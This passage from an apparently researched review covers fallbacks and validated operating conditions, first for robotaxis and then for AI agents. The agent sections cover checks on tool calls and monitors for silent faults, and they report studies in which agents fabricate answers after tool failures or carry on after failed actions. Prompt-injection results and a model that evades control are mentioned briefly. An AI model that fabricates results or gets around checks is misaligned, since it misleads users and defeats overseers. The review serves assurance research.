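Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the fleet to pull over and park, and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. This was in effect a fleet-wide fallback that people at the company had to order. Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions with dark traffic lights "more decisively".

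The change should shorten the queue, but it may also remove a human check when junctions are least predictable. During the outage, police had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. Eleven months later, Waymo recalled its fleet because cars did not always stay stopped for such hand signals. Waymo does not link the two problems in its account, but a car that crosses dark junctions with fewer confirmations needs to be good at noticing an officer directing traffic.

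Waymo's figures don't show how large the failure was. The company gave the number of signals its cars crossed, but not how many cars asked for confirmation, how long they waited or how many blocked a lane.

### What a stopped car does to everyone else

In three of the five degraded states that Cruise used to rank malfunctions, the car stops and waits for a field team. It stops at the side of the road if possible, otherwise in a safe location away from junctions, and in the worst case in its lane of travel. In the mildest state, the car keeps working until the end of the day, and in the next, it completes its trip under stricter limits and returns to base. Exponent reproduces the five states from Cruise's 2022 safety report.

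For the people outside the car, the harm from such a stop depends on the place and on how long the car stays there. Roughly,

harm of a stop = harm per minute at that place × minutes until the car moves.

A robotaxi that stops for two minutes across the exit of a fire station could cause a serious problem, even though a ten-minute stop in a quiet side street may do almost no harm. SAE International's definition of a minimal risk condition covers little of this because it is about the risk of a crash, and a parked robotaxi can block an ambulance without one.

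After robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas responded with new rules that will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of driverless fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A response plan can reduce the minutes in the formula, for instance by telling a fire crew whom to call and how to get the car moved. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars by December 2025. Training helps, but it leaves first responders to carry out part of the operator's fallback while they are attending to an emergency. A car that clears the way by itself, or stops somewhere harmless in the first place, takes none of their time.

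### The recalls and the freeway restriction of 2026

In the cases described so far, the cars had at least begun to respond to a problem. In Waymo's 2026 freeway incidents, by contrast, the cars kept driving at speed in places they should have avoided.

Two Waymo recalls cover these events. A robotaxi recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company can usually remedy with a software update. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), gives the dates of the spring events. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the November recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet.

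| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What people did in response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars passed ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of known closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day, began to update the software on 16 June and began to resume service on 25 June |
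| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane incidents | Waymo updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | California restricted freeway driving on 11 November, and Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide |

The June filing attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. If the software did not recognise the zone, nothing could have started a fallback, and the remedy is better detection. Better detection would not help if the software recognised the zone but gave more weight to avoiding another danger. In that case, the software needs to rank the closure higher.

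On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall concerned a defect that made the response to a detected hazard too weak: a car might detect a flooded lane and slow down, but not stop.

Waymo's June remedy addressed both possibilities on freeways. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available for cars that still entered a zone. The autumn incidents show that this was not enough. Waymo issued a further update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). That was not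 enough either, as three more cars drove into closed lanes three days later.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) concluded that Waymo's freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". It cited two incidents, which Potter describes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down. According to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026), the freeway restriction covers both the commercial permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To resume driverless freeway service, it must satisfy the DMV that its system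 reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

The traffic break is an especially hard case. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that debris or an accident further on can be cleared. There may be no cone or sign, and no map would show the closure, which exists only because of how the police are driving. Hogan had never seen a traffic break before he moved to California, but he slowed down anyway, because an officer swerving in front of him with flashing lights probably didn't want him to pass.

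On the same day as the freeway recall, Waymo filed another for junctions where a person directs traffic, because its cars had not always stayed stopped when police signalled them to. Rivers reports that a software update had fixed this before the filing, while the freeway problem still had no remedy beyond keeping the cars off freeways.

Waymo has been much quicker to narrow its operating conditions than to develop software that recognises their limits. It restricted freeway driving one day after the May events, but the new recognition software took four weeks and did not solve the problem. NHTSA (2026) records that every affected vehicle had tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April, the day of the flood. The full remedy was then still under development.

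### How common are these failures?

Waymo's cars are safe by the usual measures. The company reports that they have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and by December 2025 they had driven more than 100 million miles without a human driver. Cruise described the 2023 collision as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles.

Waymo's crash figures are based on far more driving than Cruise's. If Cruise's true injury rate was constant, a first injury after five million miles is consistent with a rate anywhere from one injury per 1.4 million miles to one per 200 million (an approximate 95% interval). That range is too wide to tell whether Cruise's cars were more or less dangerous to pedestrians than human drivers.

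Crash rates also leave out most of the events in this section. The eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, about two a week, are not in a crash count because they involved no collisions or injuries. The cars that stalled in the outage are not counted either, unless somebody hit one. Waymo's crash record and California's finding of an imminent hazard can both be right, because the record averages over all driving, most of it in ordinary conditions, while the finding concerns what happens when a car encounters a road crew. The 100 million miles are especially weak evidence about freeways, because Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only a month before it cited the figure.

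The recall notices report how many times the cars entered closed freeway lanes but not how many closures they encountered, so the failure rate can't be calculated from them. Eleven incidents in 10,000 encounters would be a failure rate of about 0.1%, while eleven in 50 would be 22%.

Incident reports similarly miss fallbacks that work. Cruise designed its pull-over manoeuvre to get cars out of active traffic, and the manoeuvre may well have prevented rear-end collisions on other occasions. Investigations of the October crash could not count those occasions, so they cannot establish whether the manoeuvre did more harm than good overall.

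Much of the evidence also comes from the companies. Exponent worked for Cruise, relied on its data and did not review its wider safety systems. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's report documents internal discussions at Cruise at length but none at General Motors. Even so, both firms were frank about Cruise's failings, and Exponent's timings would be hard to obtain any other way.

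Quinn Emanuel's findings also show how a report can omit the fallback. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. At those briefings, staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event but did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead officials, and blamed poor leadership and a fixation on showing that the Nissan had caused the crash. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. An account that ended at the first impact would have been accurate about the Nissan but would have omitted the dragging, the only part of the event that Cruise's fallback caused.

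### Design lessons

The Cruise case supports a strict test for any fallback that involves further movement. Let p be the probability that a person is under or against the car, D the harm of moving if so, and S the harm of staying put. Moving is the better choice only if

p · D < S, or p < S / D.

If dragging someone is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a city lane for a few minutes, the car should move only when p, the chance that moving would drag someone, is below 0.1%. Cruise's car had tracked the woman only intermittently in the two seconds or so before the impact, so it could not justifiably be that confident that she was clear. On a fast road, S, the harm from staying stopped, is larger because the next vehicle may hit both the car and the person, so the threshold rises. But unless the system can estimate p well, it should stay where it is and get a person to look.

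The same case suggests specifying when a stop may end. Cruise's car stood still for a twentieth of a second before moving again. In the hand-signal recall, cars that had correctly stopped also moved off too soon. The same happened in an earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), in which cars stopped for school buses but moved off while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out. For each kind of stop, designers can list the conditions that must be met before the car moves, such as the stop arm being retracted or a remote assistant confirming that nobody is under the car.

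Designers can learn from the outage to test a fallback with the whole fleet using it at once. A fallback that depends on a shared resource, such as remote staff, also needs a version for when that resource runs out. A car could ask for confirmation before it reaches the junction, while it still has somewhere harmless to wait. The operator could also set a number of unanswered requests above which the fleet accepts no new trips and cars begin to park. Waymo's staff made a similar decision during the outage, but a rule set in advance could have taken effect sooner.

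The freeway recalls are a reason to keep a system away from limits it cannot reliably detect. An operator who knows of a planned closure can route cars around it before the trip starts, so safety does not depend on a car interpreting the cones correctly. This reduces service somewhat, and it does not help when police start a traffic break without notice. In those cases, the car must respond cautiously to signs it cannot interpret, and that response must take priority over its other goals, including passing a slow vehicle.

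## How can an agent's validated conditions be written down?

An operating limit is useful only if something can check it, as the closed freeway lanes showed. Vehicle engineers start from an established list of things to check, such as road type, weather and speed. AI agents have no standard list, so whoever deploys an agent must first decide what to check.

### From roads to AI systems in general

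*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security company Trail of Bits, is an early proposal to use ODDs outside driving. Khlaaf argues that most assessments of AI systems examine general properties without specifying where people will use the system. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses, and therefore too many risks, to assess this way. Aviation regulators avoid the problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying vehicles in general. Khlaaf would likewise require a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

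Her ODD has five categories: the application domain, the people involved, the "vector" (the part of the system where harm could arise, such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through all five for every hazard. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents some groups. The domain is human health, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the possible effect is a missed cancer. She rates the hazard's severity as critical and its frequency as probable.

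The categories help people find hazards before deployment, but a running system can't use them to check whether it is still within its limits, because no program can test for "human health". *Grading the Graders* (2026), which borrows the ODD for software that verifies models' reasoning, sets a stricter standard by requiring an ODD to be a checkable condition on the inputs, declared in advance. "Polynomial equations of degree at most 4 with real coefficients" qualifies, but "problems the system usually solves" would not. Definitions that meet this standard are narrow and imply nothing about inputs outside them.

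Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from what can be checked by a guard, a simpler component that monitors an AI system's actions and can override them. A guard gives strong assurance only if engineers can verify it by conventional means, which rules out guards that need machine learning to perceive the world. An AI-controlled aircraft that is safe within a set block of airspace can have a good guard, because ordinary navigation equipment can detect the boundary. A self-driving car in a city is much harder to guard, because recognising pedestrians and reading signs takes machine learning.

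For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby propose the *micro-ODD*, a set of circumstances narrow enough for one simple guard to cover. In dense traffic, the guard might be a forward-looking radar that triggers emergency braking. On a highway, it might use longer-range cameras and reduce the car's speed. A detector recognises which micro-ODD the car is in and selects the matching guard. They think this task may be simple enough to do without AI, but they don't demonstrate it, and Waymo's difficulty recognising closed lanes is a reason for caution.

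They also suggest changing the job to make a guard possible, for instance by running an autonomous shuttle on its own track instead of in traffic. Similarly, the owner of an office agent can give it a mailbox that receives only invoices.

### Three layers with different information

Bensalem and colleagues designed their three-layer architecture specifically for agents built on language models. Each layer has information that the previous one lacked. Their running example is a care-home robot that must visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check on the residents, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods.

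| Layer | Information available | What it checks | In the care home |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | the request, the user's role and the policies, but no observation of the world | whether the plan matches the request and the rules | it rejects a plan that omits the water |
| Operational | also sensor data, the estimated state of the world and the ODD | whether the agent may act here and now, and how freely | it blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
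| Functional | also the agent's movements as they happen | whether each movement stays within its limits | it halts the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

Checking the plan in advance cannot reveal the procedure in Room 15, because two runs with the same request and the same plan are identical at the user layer even if the room is free in one and closed in the other. The operational layer has a similar limit. Two runs that begin in the same circumstances can end differently, because people move and a model's output varies. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a system with fewer than three separately certified stages leaves at least one kind of safety uncertified.

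This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because no system that checks at all three stages could be a counterexample. They count even a single component that checks in three steps as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries. Their argument does show that a system must check again when relevant information arrives. It also assumes that authorisation must come before any action, because physical actions are generally irreversible. Software actions are sometimes reversible, so a later check may be enough for some agents. Keeping the boundaries visible is still useful in practice, because auditors can then measure how often each layer fails.

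The ODD belongs to the operational layer and has five dimensions:

- *physical*: the layout, obstacles and how things move
- *perceptual*: which sensors are available and how well they can see
- *contextual*: the time of day, how many people are present and which areas are restricted
- *governance*: who has authorised what, and where particular policies apply
- *social or normative*: restricted roles and privacy.

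The last two, which vehicle standards lack, mean that a robot that can easily cross a crowded hospital corridor may still be outside its ODD if the hospital bars robots at that hour. The layer's verdict is yes or no, and the same estimate of the world always produces the same verdict, so auditors can reproduce it. But a wrong estimate may produce the same wrong verdict every time.

An *assume-guarantee contract* connects each layer to the next. It specifies that if an assumption holds, a guarantee will hold with a certain probability. The user layer assumes that an authorised person made the request, and guarantees a plan that complies with the policies. The operational layer assumes such a plan, and guarantees that execution stays inside the operational design domain. The functional layer assumes that execution stays inside this domain, and guarantees that the robot avoids collisions, limits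 its force, and corrects itself or stops after any violation.

An ordinary contract guarantees nothing when one of its assumptions fails. Bensalem and colleagues would prefer contracts in which a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee only a little. Such contracts need a measure of how far a situation is from the assumed one, and no such measure exists yet for the plans that language models write.

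Within the ODD, the autonomy envelope applies. Bensalem and colleagues write its three limits as

E(w) = (L, Π, H),

where w is the estimated state of the world, L the autonomy level, Π the permitted actions and tools, and H the distance to the next checkpoint. They do not specify a scale for L. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, offer one with four levels: the agent suggests actions, proposes a plan for approval, executes within limits and escalates when unsure, or acts alone within its limits and reports afterwards. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has five, based on how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume.

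Tuan and Sanyal also write out a complete envelope for a financial compliance agent. The agent may flag suspicious transactions, file reports and escalate cases, but it may not approve loans or trade. It must never tell customers that it has filed a report about them. This envelope describes what the agent is certified to do, whereas the one in Bensalem and colleagues' architecture depends on w, so it can shrink during a run, as a fallback requires.

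### From three layers to one probability

Let U, O and F be the events that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. By the chain rule of probability,

P(safe) = P(U) · P(O | U) · P(F | U and O).

If the three factors are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, then P(safe) = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.941. Multiplying the factors is exact even if the layers don't fail independently, because the conditional probabilities already account for any dependence between them.

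Now suppose that the same figures are marginal probabilities, meaning that somebody measured each layer over all runs, whatever the other layers did. Multiplying them would be correct only if the layers were independent. Without that assumption, there is still a lower bound, which is 1 minus the sum of the failure probabilities:

P(safe) ≥ 1 − (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03) = 0.94.

The true value is 0.94 if no two layers fail in the same run. It is 0.97 if the two better layers fail only in runs where the weakest fails too. The range widens quickly as the layers get worse. For the values Bensalem and colleagues use as an illustration (0.95, 0.90 and 0.92), P(safe) could be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.90. Strengthening other layers cannot make up for a bad one, since the whole system is never safer than its weakest layer.

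A figure such as 0.941 also needs a unit. For an agent that makes payments in batches of 200, 0.941 per batch means that about 6 batches in 100 break a guarantee, while 0.941 per payment means that about 12 payments in every batch do.

These probabilities are difficult to estimate for a real agent. Each step depends on the steps before it, so formulas for independent trials do not apply. A developer who replaces the model also has to measure everything again. If several layers use the same model, one weakness can make them fail together. The lower bound is still valid then, but it may be too pessimistic to be useful.

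### An agent that pays invoices

For example, an agent might pay a company's supplier invoices in batches of 200. It reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order in the accounting system, and instructs the bank to pay. The company has tested the agent under the conditions below (the figures are invented).

| Condition | Tested range | How to check it | What the check cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
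| Suppliers | on the approved list, with bank details unchanged for 30 days | compare the supplier number and account number with the list | that the supplier really sent this invoice, or that the list is right |
| Amounts | up to €5,000 per invoice and €400,000 per batch | compare each amount with the limit and keep a running total | that the company owes the money |
| Services | the tested versions of the accounting system and bank interface, answering within 5 seconds | read the version numbers, time each call and request a record whose contents are known | that other prompt, well-formed answers are correct |
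| Instructions | the finance team's standing instructions, word for word | before each payment, compare the text the model receives with the approved copy | that the model will follow them, or that text in an invoice will not influence it |
| Working hours | Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 16:00, except bank holidays | read the clock and the calendar | that the day is ordinary: the company may be in the middle of a merger |
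| Available approver | a named person who has responded within the last 30 minutes | send a short request and record the response | that the person will read what they approve |

The instructions check would have detected the problem in Summer Yue's inbox, where compaction removed her order to wait. The other checks are just as simple, and ordinary code can perform all of them.

The agent's limits would need to be checked in code, because putting them only in its prompt would not be enough. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of programs that hand part of their logic to language models, points out that a required property of a model's output holds only where the program checks it. In the programs studied, 48% of model outputs affected which code ran next or were themselves executed. The researchers found 114 missing checks that could contribute to an attack, across 60 mechanisms.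 They triggered 38 of these mechanisms in running programs, and adding the missing check in code stopped all 38 exploits.

The table will need its last column even if the code improves. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank that ran an agent for detecting money laundering in shadow mode, meaning alongside the bank's normal process. The agent handled 27 new-customer cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names dropped the marks from Vietnamese letters. A test that checked only whether the screening had run would have passed. The invoice agent could make a similar mistake if it matched suppliers by name, so the table uses numbers instead.

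Testing each row separately does not validate every combination. For example, the agent may fail when a slow bank interface coincides with a nearly full batch. If each of the six conditions has just three settings that matter, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. The company can test the combinations it expects most often and exclude those it considers dangerous.

The table fits the three layers fairly well. The user layer can check the instructions before the batch begins, and the operational layer can check the services, the hours and the approver. The invoice agent has no body to control, so the nearest equivalent of the functional layer is a check on each payment as the agent proposes it. The physical dimension of the ODD has no obvious equivalent, except perhaps the services the agent depends on.

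The agent's normal envelope might let it execute within limits (L); read invoices, match orders and make payments (Π); and make up to 50 payments between checkpoints (H). It can then pay out at most 50 × €5,000 = €250,000 between checkpoints. Reducing H to 10 lowers this maximum to €50,000, even if every check in the suppliers row has failed. If the approver stops responding, the envelope could let the agent prepare payments but not make them.

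### What has been tested

Bensalem and colleagues ran no experiments, and the probabilities in their worked example are illustrative. The best evidence for any part of the architecture concerns contracts on tool calls. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks each call before the tool runs. Its rules can test which tool the agent is calling, whether a value belongs to an allowed set, whether a number is below a limit, what permissions the caller has, and how often the agent has already made the call. Rules can also depend on order, such as a contract that permits refunds of up to $42 after approval. Under that contract, ContrAgent blocks a $50 refund even when the approval exists.

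Like the contracts in the three-layer design, these separate assumptions about the surroundings from guarantees about the agent. If the invoice agent receives an €8,000 invoice, its surroundings have left the validated conditions, but the agent has done nothing wrong. If it tries to pay €8,000, it has broken a rule, and blocking that payment may not be enough, because whatever caused the attempt could affect the next payment.

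Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on a benchmark with 40 customer-service tasks in each of seven domains, such as banking and healthcare. The benchmark supplies a written procedure that permits some tasks and forbids others. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
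| A second model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. On tasks with ten or more constraints, the success rate fell to 18% with the prompt but stayed at 77% or above with ContrAgent.

These are strong results for enforcement, but Xiao and colleagues derived the contracts from the same procedures that the benchmark uses for scoring, so the test could not show whether the rules were wrong or incomplete. On another benchmark, they left out rules that require looking up facts in a database, as an invoice agent would to check for recent changes to a supplier's bank details. Two of the three authors are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

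Tuan and Sanyal tested a different step, generating test scenarios from written regulations and business rules. Their scenarios still missed about half of the regulatory requirements, covering 48.3%, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on user personas. The advantage over simply prompting a model for scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Bensalem and colleagues argue for the rest of the architecture, but they have not shown that an operational layer can reliably determine whether a software agent is inside its ODD, that a shrinking envelope reduces harm, or that anyone can estimate the probabilities well enough to certify a system.

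### Can a general-purpose agent have an ODD?

The invoice agent has one job, so its conditions fit in a table. But people value general-purpose agents for handling tasks that nobody listed in advance. According to *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), people can define an autonomous system's objectives only partially or implicitly, which leaves the machine to fill in the details. To list every condition, the owner would have to settle many of those details beforehand. Feakins, Habli and Morgan warn in *What's Your Context* (2025) that general-purpose AI can exceed the context-specific bounds of established safety methods. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the hazards of a general-purpose system depend on how people use it, so an analysis would have to consider every function and every environment.

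One option is to write conditions for each task instead of for the agent. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) describes how a bounded context turns a general-purpose model into a specialised "Job Performer", and *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) argues that users ultimately need validation of the application they are using. The same model could then pay invoices under one set of conditions and book travel under another. Bloomfield and Rushby count travel booking among the specific functions whose hazards people can foresee. A narrow task can also remove hazards. For example, a system for medical advice has no need to query its model about making chemical weapons.

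A table works for recurring tasks, but it takes too long to write and test for a ten-minute errand. Setting conditions for each tool is more practical for such errands, because a deployment has far fewer tools than possible tasks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the software around a model can already set the level of autonomy separately for each tool. However, conditions on individual tools can miss harmful combinations. An agent that may read confidential files and send email can leak the files without breaking either tool's conditions. With 20 tools there are 190 pairs to consider, and longer sequences need checking too.

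A second way to avoid listing tasks is to limit the effects an agent can have, whatever its task. The aircraft's airspace boundary is one such limit. An office agent could have a spending cap, a ban on sending data outside the company, and a delete command that only moves files to a recoverable folder.

Limits on effects cap some harms, but they don't make the agent's choices correct. Under its €5,000 limit, the invoice agent can still pay €4,900 to the wrong approved supplier. Xiao and colleagues found similar gaps when they replayed recorded attacks in which hostile text in a tool's output tries to redirect an agent. Their contracts, without any component to flag the hostile text, reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no harmful tool call, for example because the agent only gave a bad answer. The remaining 18% led to calls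 whose values were all legitimate.

Refusal by default covers whatever the written conditions leave out. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent acts freely inside a "delegation envelope", asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. People need not approve every action, because they can approve rules instead, as institutions already do. When the agent can only estimate whether an action is authorised, the probability it needs before acting rises with the action's severity. For example, it might rename a file when it is 80% sure the action is authorised but need to be 99.9% sure to make a payment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends asking for clarification or abstaining in high-stakes fields rather than making a confident error.

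How much legitimate work a safeguard blocks depends on how precisely somebody has written the conditions. In the customer-service test, the second model and ContrAgent blocked the same share of forbidden tasks, but the second model also stopped most of the permitted ones. An owner who had to approve three-quarters of an agent's legitimate work would probably switch the safeguard off. ContrAgent avoided this problem because a detailed procedure already existed, but open-ended tasks have no such procedure.

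The objection therefore rules out a single ODD for everything a general-purpose agent might do, but the agent's authority can still be subject to conditions. An agent can read, search and draft across tasks that nobody foresaw, subject to limits on confidential data, while it can pay, delete or publish only under listed and tested conditions. This excludes some useful work, because new tasks that require an immediate irreversible action fall outside those conditions. For those tasks, a person has to authorise the action or accept that no evidence covers it.

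Conditions of use also do not replace research on the model itself. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a context such as an ODD, from "upstream" safety, which covers issues such as a model's ability to evade human control. A model that could evade control might also get around the checks in the table, so the table's reliability depends on how well the code that enforces it is separated from the agent.

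## How can anyone tell that an agent has left its validated conditions?

Once an agent's validated conditions are written down, ordinary code can check many of them, for example by comparing an amount with a limit. Other departures from these conditions are harder to detect. For example, an accounting system may respond promptly and in the right format, but with figures that are a day old. A monitor then has to infer the change from indirect evidence, and no kind of evidence reveals every departure.

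### What a monitor can look at

| Signal | Example for the invoice agent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule | a payment exceeds €5,000 | problems nobody wrote a rule for, and false data that obeys the rules |
| Out-of-distribution score | an invoice looks unlike those in the tests | false content in a familiar form |
| The model's uncertainty | the model gives its answer a 40% chance of being right | errors the model has no reason to doubt |
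| Disagreement between sources | the bank's total differs from the ledger's | errors that both sources share |
| Signs in the run | the agent calls the same tool for the fifth time | an agent that works smoothly with bad data |

An explicit rule is most useful when every correct answer must obey it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, built such a rule for tools that count database records. If N(A) is the number of records that match condition A, then

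N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

Suppose a catalogue holds 150 human tissue samples, 60 of them frozen. A correct tool counts 60 frozen samples and 90 others, which add up to 150. A tool that ignores the condition "frozen" returns 150 for both counts, and the sum is 300. The first count of 150 would have looked normal on its own. Such faults are common. Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research databases, and 11 silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request. One count was 691 times too large. But a fault can also distort all the counts consistently, so that they still add up. On six fault types that the researchers devised after finishing their method, this check reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

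An out-of-distribution score doesn't require a list of possible problems, but it can flag a valid invoice that is unusual and miss a false one that looks familiar. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) applies a related method to tool results. Its software derives rules from fault-free runs, for instance that a price is always positive, and flags any result that breaks one. On the harder workflows of ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool faults, it flagged 79.6% of silent faults and 1.39% of correct results. It flagged only about 46% of faults that were based on real incidents and written by someone who had not seen the types of rule. Among these, it flagged 83% of errors visible in a structured value, but only 22% of errors inside plausible text.

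A monitor can also ask the model how confident it is. In experiments by Dip and colleagues, stated confidence averaged 1.00 on fault-free runs and 0.43 after an external check had issued a warning. The model's confidence did respond to the evidence the check supplied. Without such a warning, the model may have no reason to lower its confidence when bad data looks normal.

Comparing sources works only if they can fail independently. When Dip and colleagues sent every call twice, agents still gave wrong answers in 74.4% of runs with faults, compared with 74.0% when each call was sent once, because the tool repeated its mistake. Having a second model judge each result helped little more, as 70.8% of answers were wrong even when software blocked the results that the model rejected. The figure fell to 6.1% when the second model was also given new evidence, namely the extra counts needed for the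 identity above.

Signs in the run include repeated calls, unusual length and actions that change nothing. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to message two employees about their passwords. The agent failed to open the second chat but carried on as if it had, and sent the second employee's message to the first. A monitor that compared the page before and after the click could have caught this, but it would miss an agent whose actions all succeed but whose data is wrong.

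### Do agents notice faults by themselves?

A separate monitor would matter less if agents reliably noticed bad results. Researchers test whether they do by breaking a component on purpose and recording what follows, a method called fault injection. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and share trading. Each trial had either no fault or one of four. Three of the faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth was a silent corruption, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or an item dropped from a list.

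The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning and a standard version: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Another model then labelled each agent's next message by whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its labels matched a human's in 85.9% of the cases that both labelled.

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a silent fault. They also did so in 26.8% of fault-free trials in which the tool call had succeeded. This last figure shows that 58.8% overstates how many silent faults the agents recognised. Suppose they would raise a groundless complaint equally often whether or not there was a fault. The share s that they really noticed then satisfies

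0.588 = s + (1 − s) · 0.268,

which gives s ≈ 0.44. The same correction for explicit errors gives 0.88.

The three explicit faults call for different responses, yet their detection rates were within a percentage point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result. Telling agents to check briefly whether each result was as expected did not improve detection of silent faults, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. That test covered one sentence and one pair of Claude models, so a better prompt might still help. Detection was also judged from what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it.

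Silent faults had little effect on the final state of the simulated systems. After a corruption, 60.4% of trials ended in the same state as a fault-free run, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. But this measure leaves out what the agent told the user, so it misses cases where the agent reads a wrong price and reports it without changing the database.

### When agents make up answers

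Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured those reports directly. They gave agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, injected nine kinds of fault, and compared each final answer with the truth. An answer counted as fabricated if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result. The table shows results for five of the nine kinds of fault, averaged over four models.

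| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 across "all rows" when the answer was 48,750. Over all 2,100 runs with faults, fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, with Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 at about 19%. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of the runs with partial data.

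Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and the moment of failure fixed and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after an explicit refusal. This is good evidence that plausible but misleading data causes agents to fabricate.

The same study shows a weakness in monitors that look for loops. When faults persisted, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. After partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. An alarm for repeated calls would therefore mostly flag agents that were about to admit failure.

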